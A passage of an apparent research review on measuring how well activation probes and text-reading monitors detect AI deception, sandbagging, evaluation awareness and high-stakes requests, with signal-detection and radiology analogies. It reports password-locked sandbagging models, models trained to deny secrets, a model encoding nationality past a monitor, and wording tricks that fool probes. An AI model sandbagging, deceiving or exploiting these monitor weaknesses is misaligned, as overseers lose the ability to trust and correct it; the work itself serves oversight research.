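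*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* covers a broader category of interactions, those that could lead to significant harm, such as requests for medical advice. The researchers trained probes on about 8,000 examples written by GPT-4o and tested them on six other datasets, most of them written by people. Each test set was half high-stakes and half low-stakes material from the same source, so the two halves were fairly similar. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data.

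Their best probe on Llama-3.3-70B had an average AUC of 0.916 and caught 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false-alarm rate. The equal-spread formula predicts 35% for that AUC, which is close but slightly low. The formula may work better here than for Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues because the hit rate and the AUC were both measured against the same harmless cases. Probes on smaller models did almost as well, with average AUCs of 0.913 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.887 for Llama-3.1-8B.

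The best language model that read the text caught 55% at the same false-alarm rate. It needed about a million times as much computation as a probe, not counting the computation that produces the activations the probe reuses. Neither hit rate is good enough for a monitor that blocks users. The researchers suggest using the probe as a first filter with a false-alarm rate of 20% to 40%, where it catches many more cases. The second stage would still have to read at least a fifth of all traffic.

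The researchers also wrote about a hundred prompts to trick their probe. It flagged a question about leaving through "emergency exit doors" to collect a food delivery, and stopped flagging it when they removed the word "emergency". Humour sometimes lowered the scores of dangerous requests, as did responsible-sounding language, such as a prompt that advocated "responsible money laundering". The probe did far better on the test sets than a classifier based on word statistics, so it was not just counting suspicious words, but individual words could still cause errors.

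### Probes against monitors that read the text

Reading activations is worthwhile only if it takes less compute than reading the text or catches something the text doesn't show. It takes far less compute, but the evidence on whether it catches what the text doesn't show is mixed.

In July 2026, 19 teams competed in Aletheia's Quest, a contest to detect lies by models of 27 billion to 120 billion parameters from three families. Only one of the two tracks allowed detectors to use the models' internals. The research group EleutherAI led both tracks for most of the month. Its text-only method used a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, as a judge. The judge first answered the user's question without seeing the suspect model's reply, then broke that reply into separate claims and assessed them.

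The validation data consisted of two sets called Iris and Notus. These are the average AUCs over the three model families:

| Detector | Iris | Notus |
|---|---|---|
| Organizers' simple judge | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| One of the organizers' probes | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| EleutherAI, text only | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| EleutherAI, text and internals | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Adding internals to EleutherAI's method helped a little on average, though it lowered the AUC for one of the three families on Notus. Most of the internal information came from asking each suspect model whether its own reply had been honest and comparing the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". The team used a linear probe only on transcripts with tool use where the judge found no factual claims to check. SAIN, which overtook EleutherAI on both validation leaderboards on the last day, also scored slightly higher with internals, at about 0.97 compared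 with 0.95 without them.

The contest favoured text readers because most of its lies were about facts, such as the capital of Wyoming, which a judge can check against its own memory. EleutherAI showed how much this helps in an experiment on Gemma 3 27B. It chose 60 trivia questions that the model answered correctly in all five attempts and 60 that it got wrong every time, and paired each with the same reply, "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." The reply was therefore a lie for the 60 questions the model could answer, but its wording gave no clue as to which those were.

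Three judges still achieved AUCs between 0.66 and 0.76. Checking whether Qwen 3.5 9B could answer a question did better, with an AUC of about 0.82. Language models learn from much the same text, so whether one can answer a question is a good predictor of whether another can.

Judges can't use that shortcut when a model lies about itself. They did no better than chance on denials that couldn't be checked against facts outside the model. Denying a hidden goal or a secret side task is a lie of this sort, and probes have shown a clearer advantage on such lies, as in the sabotage tests by Hollinsworth and colleagues. Text readers may therefore be weakest on the most dangerous lies, but the contest data included too few of these to confirm it.

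### Evaluation awareness

Probes for evaluation awareness have the weakest results, partly because it is hard to establish when a model has recognized a test. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, the 2025 study that tried all 80 layers of a model, used the source of a prompt as a proxy for recognition, as did most later work. Prompts from benchmarks count as tests, and prompts from real users as ordinary use.

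*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* applied this approach to six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. It fitted probes on the 16 matched pairs of prompts described earlier, then tested them on 100 prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, and 100 from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. At the best layer, the AUC was above 0.7 for every model. The study doesn't emphasize hit rates, but with an AUC of 0.7 and equal spreads, a probe would catch about 6% of test prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate and 29% at 10%.

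The headline figures appear to be the highest points on curves that show the AUC on the test prompts at every layer, and choosing the highest point inflates the AUC. Suppose a probe is worthless at all 80 layers of a model, so that its true AUC is always 0.5. With 100 prompts of each kind, the measured AUC at each layer has a standard error of about 0.04. If the errors were independent, the highest measured AUC would average about 0.60 by luck, or 0.72 with only 20 prompts of each kind. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real inflation is smaller, though not zero.

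The six-model study averaged its results over ten random samples of test prompts, so this kind of luck can't explain AUCs above 0.7. But results varied so much between layers that the best layer for MASK may be a poor choice for another benchmark, and more samples from the same two sources don't solve that problem. At several layers, especially in the Olmo models, the AUC was below chance. In the Nemotron model, a probe on the last token had an AUC of about 0.8 in the earliest layers and close to chance in the rest. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* avoided the problem by choosing its layer through cross-validation on the training data.

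A more serious worry is that the probe may respond to something other than a test. MASK prompts and WildChat conversations differ in topic, style and length, as the six-model study acknowledges. The study argues that the probe is unlikely to have learned these features because its training pairs were matched, and it reports that random directions separated the two sources less well. But a direction learned from matched pairs can still respond to other features in new prompts. For example, a long role-play scenario may score highly because of its format, even if the model does not register it as a test. The study cites a 2026 paper by Devbunova that warns of this problem.

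If the probe measured awareness, its scores should also be higher on prompts where the model later mentions a test. The study found almost no such relationship. For four of the six models, the strongest correlation at any layer was weaker than one obtained with random directions. This is only moderate evidence against the probe, because at least 94% of the responses didn't mention a test, leaving few mentions to correlate with the scores.

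*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* tried to label each response individually instead of by the source of its prompt. Its researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognized a test, without mentioning the test in words. To check the sign, they changed the system prompt on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. The share of answers with the sign rose from 5% to 94% when the system prompt said that this was an evaluation. Responses without the sign served as the harmless cases, even if they came from benchmarks.

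The researchers then tried ten linear probes and two other kinds of tool for reading activations at 11 points between the prompt and the sign. None consistently beat chance. This should have been a fairly easy test, because the model relied on obvious cues such as the format of exam questions. The result suggests part of the earlier success came from telling datasets apart.

This result doesn't prove that probes can't detect evaluation awareness. The sign is an imperfect label for it. The researchers also fitted every probe on the original Qwen model, to keep the probes from learning what the sign meant, and then applied them to the retrained model. The retraining may have moved the representation that the probes were fitted to detect.

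### Three ways to fail on new data

When a probe fails on new data, signal detection theory can help to identify what went wrong. The unsafe scores may have moved closer to the harmless ones, the scores may have become more spread out, or both groups may have shifted relative to the threshold. The example probe with a d' of 3 catches 75% of unsafe cases at a 1% false-alarm rate. This is how each change would affect it:

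| Change | AUC | Hits and false alarms at the old threshold | Hits with a new threshold at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 75%, 1% | 75% |
| The unsafe mean falls from 3 to 1.5 | 0.86 | 20%, 1% | 20% |
| The harmless standard deviation doubles | 0.91 | 75%, 12% | 5% |
| Both means rise by 1 | 0.98 | 95%, 9% | 75% |

A new threshold completely fixes the shift in both means, and setting it requires only new harmless cases. It doesn't help when the unsafe mean is lower, which requires a better probe. When the harmless scores spread out, a new threshold stops the extra false alarms but also loses nearly all the hits. This case has a higher AUC than the one with the lower unsafe mean, but a strict monitor gets only a quarter as many hits.

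The linear probe that Kramár and colleagues tested on very long prompts gave attacks and harmless prompts nearly the same mean score. It missed 99% of the attacks and flagged 0.5% of the harmless prompts, which gives a d' of only 0.2. In the worst cases, the order of the means reverses, as in Natarajan and colleagues' dataset with an AUC of 0.374. EleutherAI ran five linear probes on varied deception datasets, and each probe ranked honest cases above deceptive ones on at least one unfamiliar dataset. Reversing the sign of the score would correct the ranking on such a dataset, but an operator would need labelled lies to know that this was necessary, and the reversed probe would then fail on the original data.

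A wider spread of harmless scores is harder to recognize in published results, because AUC can also fall when the group means move closer together. Most harmless requests contain nothing that raises the probe's score, but a few, like the trick question about emergency exits, contain a word or topic that raises it sharply. For Kramár and colleagues' selected probe, the false-alarm rate was about ten times as high on harmless security questions as on ordinary coding requests. If an operator adds such questions, the harmless scores spread out. An evaluator with access to the scores can check for this by comparing their standard deviation in the harmless group before and after the change.

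A probe that separates two classes well can still have low accuracy if its scores are shifted relative to the threshold. In Aletheia's Quest, one of the organizers' probes had an AUC of 0.854 for Qwen on Iris, but its balanced accuracy (the average of the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate) was exactly 50%, the same as guessing. If the two classes' scores had equal spreads, a well-placed threshold would have given about 77%. Another of their probes had an AUC of 0.950 and a balanced accuracy of 63.5%, when about 88% was possible under the same assumption.

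Long prompts had a similar effect on one of the probes that Kramár and colleagues based on maxima. It caught every long attack but flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts. Judging from their percentages, there seem to have been 231 attacks, which gives a d' of about 3.0 with the log-linear correction. The probe's scores still separated the attacks from the harmless prompts well, but longer prompts raised the scores of both groups. Gao's monitor for hijacked agents, which exceeded its false-alarm limit on new tasks, may have had the same problem.

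When the means have moved closer together or the spread has grown, better training data often helps. In Kumar's work, training on varied styles restored most of the lost performance. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, as few as 32 labelled examples from the new source raised the AUC, and with more examples the probe outperformed the best prompted language model. Such examples are easy to get for medical questions, but nobody has 32 confirmed cases of a model scheming in real use.

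An update to the monitored model can change its activations even if the traffic stays the same. The six-model study measured this for evaluation awareness by refitting its probe at four stages in the training of two Olmo models. Between the base model and the version trained on example answers, the cosine between the two probe directions was 0.72 for the smaller model and 0.83 for the larger one. A cosine of 1 means that the directions are identical, and 0 that they are at right angles. Later training hardly changed the direction, with cosines of at least 0.998.

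If activations vary equally in all directions, using an old probe on an updated model multiplies d' by this cosine. With a cosine of 0.72, a probe that would have a d' of 3 if refitted has only 2.2, and its hit rate at 1% false alarms is 43% instead of 75%. With a cosine of 0.998, the loss is negligible. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the loss could be larger or smaller. Scores can also shift even when the cosine is high, so after even a small update, an operator should run the probe on fresh harmless cases to check that the threshold still gives the intended false-alarm rate.

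## How can a monitor be scored when the truth is uncertain?

An evaluator who counts hits and false alarms must already know which cases are unsafe. A person can usually label a request for help with a cyberattack by reading it. Deception is harder to label because it depends on what a model believed and what it was trying to do, and nobody can observe either directly. Wrong labels can make a monitor look better or worse than it is.

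### Doubtful examples of deception

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that a lack of examples anyone can label with confidence is the main thing holding back research on deception detectors. They focus on strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something, and describe three obstacles to recognizing it.

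One difficulty is that misleading behaviour can be a reflex rather than strategic deception. An opossum plays dead by instinct. A poker player deceives strategically, because they bluff to make an opponent believe something and would act differently against an opponent who was sure to see through it.

Language models can be hard to place on this scale. In one experiment, a model summarized loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decision. Training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured backgrounds in more critical language, which got the information past the monitor. It may have planned this or just acquired a habit of criticizing some nationalities. Smith and colleagues guess the second, because the training task was so narrow,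 but they can't say without further investigation whether a good deception detector should raise an alarm.

Role-play is another obstacle, because researchers often get models to deceive by putting them in fictional scenarios. In one scenario from the honesty benchmark MASK, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House, and the President asks whether they are still secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro told the President that they were, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story. A model that says something false while playing a character may not be trying to deceive anyone. When Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect such prompts in real use, all except Gemma rated most parts of MASK as much less plausible than prompts from real developers. The same doubt applies to the insider-trading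 scenario that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used, where the model plays a trading bot.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a Chinese model. Gemini maintained that it was Qwen under questioning, and stopped only after long interrogation with convincing evidence or in response to contrived prompts. But when the system prompt said "Pretend you are Qwen", Gemini dropped the role as soon as it was told "You can stop roleplaying now". In the first case, Gemini's claim to be Qwen is false but may be sincere.

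The three obstacles have a common cause. If we know two of what someone believes, wants and does, we can often work out the third. An animal's wants are fairly predictable, so we can infer its beliefs from its actions. A language model's wants are uncertain, its beliefs shift with the context, and in a plain conversation its only actions are more statements.

### Ways around the problem

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds valuable but insufficient. One is to look only for statements the model believes to be false, as Hollinsworth and colleagues do. They count a model as believing something if the conversation contains clear evidence for it, if the model says it without pressure to say otherwise, or if the model could not have done well in training without learning it. Their 163,016 training transcripts rely on evidence in the conversation or on well-known facts, so a reader can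 check the labels without studying the model. They estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong. However, another AI model supplied the "true" answers, and it may make some of the same mistakes.

This avoids having to decide whether a model intended to deceive, but not whether it believed what it said. Deciding whether Gemini's claim to be Qwen is a knowing falsehood is as hard as deciding whether it is deception.

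A model's written reasoning can give clearer labels. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, evaluators can label the response deceptive with little doubt. But if they label every other response honest, they mislabel any deception in which the model didn't write down its intention. Suppose a model writes down its intention in half of its deceptions, and a monitor catches exactly that half. The monitor's measured hit rate would be 100%, although its true hit rate is 50%.

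Researchers can also study agents at work, whose actions may contradict their words. *DecepEval* (2026) labels a coding agent's final report as deceptive only if the report contradicts or omits evidence the agent had received, such as a failed test, in a way that could mislead the reader. *Four Bridges* (2026) uses a game in which one agent knows which room is deadly. If that agent gives the others no hint of the danger, the run counts as deceptive even if the agent never says anything false. Rules like these make labels consistent, but an agent that overlooked a failed test in a long log could still count as deceptive.

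The remaining workarounds are to train a known belief into a model, and to hope that detectors trained on simple deception also work on strategic deception. Smith and colleagues accept that these detectors might work, but object that nobody can currently check, and that a developer would want evidence before pausing a deployment because of an alarm.

### What wrong labels do to the figures

Suppose that a share α of the cases labelled unsafe are really harmless, and a share β of those labelled harmless are really unsafe. If the errors are random, mislabelled cases have the same scores as other cases of their true kind. Now draw one case from each set. With probability (1 − α)(1 − β), both labels are right, and the "unsafe" case scores higher with a probability equal to the true AUC. With probability αβ, both are wrong, and the chance is 1 − AUC. Otherwise the two cases are of the same kind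 and the chance is ½. Adding these up gives

measured AUC = ½ + (AUC − ½)(1 − α − β)

Random label errors lower the measured AUC of every useful monitor but don't change how the monitors rank, as long as the error rates in the two sets, α and β, add up to less than 1. With 10% errors in each set, for example, a true AUC of 0.99 becomes 0.89. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) describes this model of label errors and credits a 2015 paper by Menon and colleagues with showing that the detector with the best AUC on the corrupted labels also has the best AUC on the correct ones.

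Label errors can be much more common than 10%. In one dataset, the samples labelled as lies are wrong answers that models gave under pressure not to reveal dangerous knowledge. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, had another model check the answers marked as correct in the samples from Llama-3.3-70B. The checking model disagreed with 13% of the labels on honest samples and 34% of those on lies. If all these disagreements were random label errors, a perfect lie detector would have a measured AUC of about 0.77.

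Much smaller labeling errors matter at strict thresholds. If 0.5% of the "honest" cases are deceptive and a monitor catches 90% of those, its measured false-alarm rate cannot fall below 0.45%, even if it never flags a truly honest case. To bring the measured rate down to 0.1%, an evaluator has to set the threshold above most of these mislabeled cases, as with hard negatives, and the monitor then misses most other deceptions too. For the example probe with a d' of 3, these errors lower the AUC only from 0.983 to 0.981, but they lower the hit rate at a measured false-alarm rate of 0.1% from 46% to 19%.

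The obvious remedy is to reread the "honest" cases with the highest scores, since the mislabelled ones tend to be there. But an evaluator who rechecks only the flagged cases will find errors that count against the monitor and never those that count in its favour, such as deceptions that it missed and somebody labelled honest. (Medicine has a related problem called verification bias, where mainly the patients with suspicious scans get the decisive test.)

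Label errors are not always random. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) considers errors that are more likely near the boundary between the two classes, which is plausible when people do the labelling. Borderline cases tend to have middling scores, so these errors usually lower the monitor's measured performance less than the formula predicts. Errors that coincide with the monitor's mistakes are worse, because they raise its measured performance. If the labeller and the monitor both react to the word "secretly", they will agree even where both are wrong.

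### Lies, misleading truths and acted lies

Accurate labels don't help if they are labels for the wrong thing. Random label errors pull the measured AUC toward 0.5, but a monitor that detects the wrong thing can have an AUC of 1. Psychologists use the term construct validity for whether a test measures what it is supposed to.

MASK, for example, labels each answer by whether it contradicts one key statement. In one case, a model working for a church admitted that the staff knew about rodents in the building, then invented reassuring details about where the rodents were. MASK labels this answer honest because the key statement was only that the staff knew.

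People can also deceive without saying anything false. In *Bronston v. United States*, an examiner asked Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He answered that his company had held one for about six months. This was true, but he had also held personal accounts.

Smith and colleagues suggested that a detector of statements a model knows are false could catch all strategic deception, though less reliably. Berger (2026) disputes this in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*. Berger prepared 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a false answer and a true but misleading answer. When told to deceive without lying and given two examples, Gemma-2-9B chose the misleading answer 74 times, Llama-3.1-8B chose it 67 times and Mistral-7B chose it 22 times.

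Berger then trained probes to tell true statements from false ones and ran them on all the answers. The table gives the share of each kind of answer that the probes flagged, with the d' values that follow from those shares:

| Model and training data | Lies | Misleading truths | Honest answers | d' for lies | d' for misleading truths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, single statements | 84% | 54% | 23% | 1.7 | 0.8 |
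| Llama, dialogues | 84% | 74% | 7% | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Gemma, single statements | 84% | 47% | 18% | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Gemma, dialogues | 80% | 64% | 5% | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Mistral, single statements | 79% | 57% | 28% | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Mistral, dialogues | 65% | 82% | 19% | 1.3 | 1.8 |

For probes trained on single statements, d' was only about half as large for misleading truths as for lies. Training on short dialogues, in which each statement answered a question, narrowed the gap and for Mistral reversed it. But the probes trained on dialogues may have learned to detect failures to answer the question rather than deception, because some of the misleading answers avoid the question. For example, one answer to a question about what hippopotamuses eat is that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey.

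A follow-up question might help when a model has misled the user with a true statement. If the model then denies misleading the user, the denial is a lie, which a lie detector has a better chance of catching. Hollinsworth and colleagues use such questions with their probes, but they don't claim to detect misleading truths.

Lies told on instruction are another doubtful substitute for strategic deception. Natarajan and colleagues' standard training prompt is "Pretend you are a deceptive person making statements about the world." A probe trained this way may detect an instruction to deceive, which is useful if a malicious user gave the instruction. But a model that deceives for its own ends has no such instruction in its prompt.

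Even labels for plain truth can be ambiguous. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, trained models to report a secret bit, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe for the true bit, fitted only on conversations with allies, had an AUC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, so it ranked them in almost exactly the wrong order. With allies, the true bit and the answer the model is supposed to give are always the same, so the probe could have learned either. Scored as a detector of the expected answer, the same probe had an AUC of 0.994 with rivals. The AUC of 0.006 therefore doesn't show that the model suppresses the truth while it lies.

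A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation identified the true bit with an AUC of 1.000 when rivals were present, so the information was still available. However, the prompt stated the bit, and the probe may only have read a stored copy. The same ambiguity could explain why other probes ranked lies below honest answers, such as the one with an AUC of 0.374 described earlier, but Jayabahu did not test those. Avoiding the ambiguity requires training examples that would be labeled differently under each possible meaning of the label.

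### An audit whose probes nobody trusted

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether investigators can detect sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test, without being told which models are doing it. A red team prepared five models. Two, Cedar and Oak, underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a secret password, and the other three were benign. A blue team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers without training the models.

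The blue team classified only Oak correctly. It strongly suspected all three benign models and declared only Cedar fit to deploy. Yet its deception probes had given Cedar clearly raised scores on many tests, and later analysis showed that these scores fell when the password unlocked Cedar's full ability. Taylor and colleagues consider the probes arguably the most successful method of this round, but the blue team had not trusted them enough to rely on them.

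To decide what counted as a high score, the blue team compared each model's scores with its scores on a small set of ordinary chats. Maple, a benign model, looked suspicious by that standard, but the effect disappeared when the researchers later used a larger and more varied set. The red team had also trained Oak and the benign model Baobab to overuse double negatives and to repeat the options in multiple-choice questions, expecting probes to react to this. The probes did react, and the blue team could see what was setting them off but could not correct for it.

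To validate the probes, the team told each model to underperform and checked whether its deception score rose. Oak's did not, so the team rightly ignored that probe. Passing the check was only weak evidence that a probe worked, because a model told to underperform may differ internally from one trained to do so. The results were also hard to explain, and the rules required evidence that a referee could follow. At tic-tac-toe, Cedar's deception scores tended to be higher when it played correctly than when it blundered, which confused the researchers.

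The blue team had no reliable distribution of scores from harmless models to compare its scores with. It knew that only one model was benign, and one model can't show how much scores vary among benign models with odd habits. Each alarm applied to a whole model, so five models were far too few to estimate a hit rate or a false-alarm rate. It is also unclear whether Cedar was deceiving anyone. It had learned to imitate a weaker model whenever the password was missing, and Smith and colleagues think the behavior of password-locked models is probably closer to a reflex than to strategic deception.

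### Models with a known secret

Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. A model trained to say that the sky is green may believe it, or may produce the words without belief. One earlier model was supposed to secretly believe its user was a woman, but on new tasks where gender mattered, it assumed the user was a man 23% of the time.

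Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models to reason openly about a secret but deny it in their answers. One uses feminine forms when it translates a user's sentence into French, but tells the user it has no information about their gender. On these models, probes like those of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had a median balanced accuracy of 0.52, barely better than guessing, compared with 0.85 when a prompt told the model to lie. Part of the problem was the threshold, because the AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. If the scores for honest and deceptive answers were equally spread, a well-placed threshold would have given a balanced accuracy of about 0.68.

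The probes also did badly when researchers gave a model the secret about gender in a prompt instead of through training, so the probes evidently had trouble with this kind of lie either way. For a different probe, which read the activations as the model answered the question "did you lie?", accuracy on prompted lies was a poor guide to accuracy on trained ones. Its balanced accuracy was 0.85 on the prompted secret, but its median was only 0.65 on the trained models.

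Cooney and colleagues also cast doubt on the hit rates of 95% to 99% that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported at a 1% false alarm rate. The released code set the threshold using individual tokens instead of whole responses. Correcting this lowered the hit rate on one dataset from 96% to 73%.

Trained models don't fully solve the labelling problem, because verifying a hidden belief is a form of lie detection. The test can only include lies that some method already detects. Cooney and colleagues kept cases where the written reasoning revealed the belief. This selection favoured a monitor that read the same reasoning and had a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Polygraph studies that rely on confessions to establish guilt have a similar problem.

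Hollinsworth and colleagues tested more complex probes on seven of these models and one of their own. The AUC was at least 0.90 on five of the eight, but only 0.63 on a model trained to underperform at mathematics. They argue that the label was wrong, because the model doesn't necessarily believe, when asked, that it underperforms. After they added an example of the behaviour to the conversation, the AUC rose to 0.93. This is reasonable evidence, but if researchers can question the label whenever a probe fails, no result counts against the probe. In a fairer test, researchers would settle which beliefs the model holds before anyone sees the probe's scores.

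### What agreement between monitors can prove

Medical researchers often have several imperfect tests for a disease and no perfect one. They use latent class models to estimate each test's accuracy from how much the results agree. *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy* (2025) compares two such models.

Suppose three monitors each answer yes or no. There are eight possible patterns of answers, and their frequencies give seven independent numbers. The three hit rates, three false-alarm rates and the base rate make seven unknowns, so a researcher can usually solve for them without any labels.

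The simplest version assumes that the monitors' errors are independent among truly unsafe cases and among truly harmless ones. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) explains that three monitors leave no spare information to check this. A fourth adds six constraints that make a check possible, but passing it doesn't prove independence. The simplest version also assumes that the monitors are better than chance, as *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) does for repeated ratings by one language model. Without that assumption, the model would fit the data equally well with the labels "deceptive" and "honest" swapped.

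A latent class model can fit the monitors' flags perfectly and still estimate rates for the wrong property. Suppose 5% of conversations are honest but full of double negatives, and each monitor independently flags 90% of these and 1% of all other conversations, including the deceptive ones. The model would estimate a base rate of 5%, a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. These figures are correct for double negatives, but the hit rate for deception is 1%. Adding a fourth monitor with the same weakness would not reveal the error, because the model would still fit.

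Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove that if errors can depend on each other in any way, agreement alone is compatible with every base rate from 0 to 100%. Language models share much of their training data, so their errors may well be related. Outside knowledge of the error rates narrows the range, but the separate tests that measure those rates need labels. If a monitor flags 2% of conversations, and such tests show that its hit rate is at least 80% and its false-alarm rate at most 1%, the base rate is between 1.0% and 2.5%.

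Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when they are unlikely to fail for the same reason. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) lists four ways to look for strategic deception: varying the incentive to deceive, reading the model's written reasoning, comparing its actions with its stated intentions, and probing its activations. A probe that agreed with the first three would be more convincing than one that agreed only with other probes.

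### Changing the situation instead of labelling it

Varying the incentive tests whether it causes the false answer. If a model says something false only when it stands to gain, ignorance is an unlikely explanation. But the change must affect only the incentive, and the Qwen prompt shows how easily a new context can change a belief. The model may also understand the change differently from the experimenter. Smith and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B a multiple-choice question about viruses and warned it that a correct answer would help the user make a biological weapon. Gemma often gave a wrong letter, then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. The warning changed the answer, but Gemma was hardly trying to deceive the user, since it said what it was doing.

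In a later round of the sandbagging audit, the blue team could train the models. Training Cedar on one correct solution raised its test results sharply, which exposed it. But Baobab also improved by 10 percentage points on a set of hard science questions, and the team still suspected it. This method assumes that one example brings out a hidden ability without improving an honest model's performance.

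Researchers can also remove the direction that a probe reads from the model's activations and check whether the model stops deceiving, though this doesn't measure the probe's hit rate. If the model stops, the direction probably contributes to deception, unless removing it damaged the model in some other way. If the model doesn't stop, the probe may still be a good monitor, because it could be reading a by-product of deception.

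Smith and colleagues propose games as a test that needs no labelled lies. Two equally good players of a game that rewards lying should each win half the time. If one of them gets a lie detector and starts to win more often, the detector must provide useful information, though not necessarily about lies. In the game Werewolf, where a few players are secretly werewolves, a detector that recognized the werewolves would help even if it could not recognize a lie. Models in 2025 also struggled to lie well without writing out their reasoning, which an opponent with access could read. An operator also can't tell from a higher win rate where to set the threshold, or how many deceptions the monitor would catch at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

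## What does radiology teach about judging detectors?

A radiologist often can't be certain that a shadow on an X-ray is cancer, but a biopsy or a few years of follow-up usually shows whether it is. Radiologists have therefore been able to compare how well their detectors did in tests and on patients, and the results have often differed. People who evaluate internal monitors can be misled in the same ways, and they usually have no equivalent of a biopsy to reveal the mistake.

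### Separating skill from readiness to call disease

In the 1940s, researchers comparing X-ray methods for finding tuberculosis found that expert readers often disagreed with each other and with their own earlier readings of the same films. In 1960 the radiologist Lee Lusted plotted readers' misses against their false alarms. Readers who missed fewer cases tended to raise more false alarms, which meant that much of the disagreement came from differences in threshold rather than skill. Charles Metz's 1978 introduction to ROC analysis made the method widely known in medical imaging, and in 1982 John Swets and Ronald Pickett published a handbook on using it to evaluate diagnostic systems.

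The method still suits radiology because human thresholds vary. Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026) note in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* that thresholds differ from person to person and change with how common the disease is and with the drawbacks and benefits a reader has in mind. In one Dutch experiment they analyse, 12 radiologists each read the same 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, and marked the likelihood of cancer on a slider from 0 to 100, which gives a whole ROC curve for each reader.

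This design is called a multi-reader, multi-case study. It has many readers as well as many cases because both are samples, and a result should hold for new radiologists and new patients. Suppose that radiologists' true AUCs have a standard deviation of 0.03, that the luck of which cases are in the sample moves everyone's AUC up or down together by 0.02, and that each reader's AUC has a further random error of 0.02. With R readers, the standard error of the average AUC is

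√(0.03²/R + 0.02² + 0.02²/R)

The figure is 0.025 with six readers and 0.021 with sixty. Adding readers without adding cases cannot bring it below 0.02. Comparisons between two kinds of image are more precise, because much of this variation cancels when the same people read the same cases both ways. In *Dual-energy contrast-enhanced digital mammography*, six radiologists judged 148 breast lesions with and without an added contrast image. The contrast image raised their average AUC from 0.83 to 0.87, which was just statistically significant.

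In a study of an internal monitor, the trained probe and the model it monitors take the place of the radiologist. A paper that tests one probe on one model with 10,000 transcripts has almost no error from the choice of transcripts, but it gives little evidence about how well the method would work on another model. In a crossed design, researchers would train several versions of the probe on different data for each of several models, then test them all on the same prompts.

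### The cases that nobody checks

Biopsies go mostly to people whose scans look suspicious. In 1983 Colin Begg and Robert Greenes described how this distorts a test's measured accuracy, and how to correct for it. The same thing happens when reviewers mostly read the conversations that a monitor flags. Take a monitor that catches 50 of the 100 unsafe conversations in a million, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Reviewers check every alarm, but only a random tenth of the conversations without one:

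| Conversations | Unsafe | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm, checked | 50 | 9,999 |
| No alarm, checked | 5 | 98,990 |
| No alarm, not checked | 45 | 890,911 |

An evaluator who counts only the checked conversations gets a hit rate of 50 out of 55, or 91%, and a false-alarm rate of 9.2%. Both are far too high. Begg and Greenes's correction in effect counts each checked conversation without an alarm ten times, which brings the rates back to 50% and 1%. It works only if the choice of what to check depends on nothing but the alarm and other things the evaluator has recorded. The corrected hit rate is also imprecise, because it depends on just five unsafe conversations without an alarm. Allowing for chance in that number, the true hit rate could be from about 30% to 75%.

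Radiologists can also check a normal screening by waiting to see whether cancer appears before the next appointment. Such a cancer is called an interval cancer, and it is often the first sign that somebody missed something, though not always. In *The occurrence of interval cancers in the Nijmegen screening programme*, Peeters, Verbeek and colleagues (1989) reviewed the old images of 158 interval cancers and attributed 26% to errors at screening. Another 16% didn't show on an X-ray even at diagnosis, and 58% seemed to be new. Likewise, a model that behaves badly a month after a clean check may or may not have been hiding something when it was checked.

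A faster approach is to give some of the negatives a better test. In *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, researchers selected women with normal mammograms whose AI scores were in the top 6.9%, and randomly assigned those who agreed to take part to either an MRI scan or no scan. Hall (2026) reports in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* that the women who had the scan had less than a fifth the rate of "early detection failure" of those who didn't. An operator could copy this by investigating a random share of the conversations that scored just below the alarm threshold.

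Such an investigation is less reliable for finding deception than for finding tumours. Most dangerous tumours eventually grow until somebody notices them, but a successful deception may never come to light, and no test for deception is as decisive as a biopsy. The investigation works better for misuse, where a victim may report the attack.

### Easy cancers and hard ones

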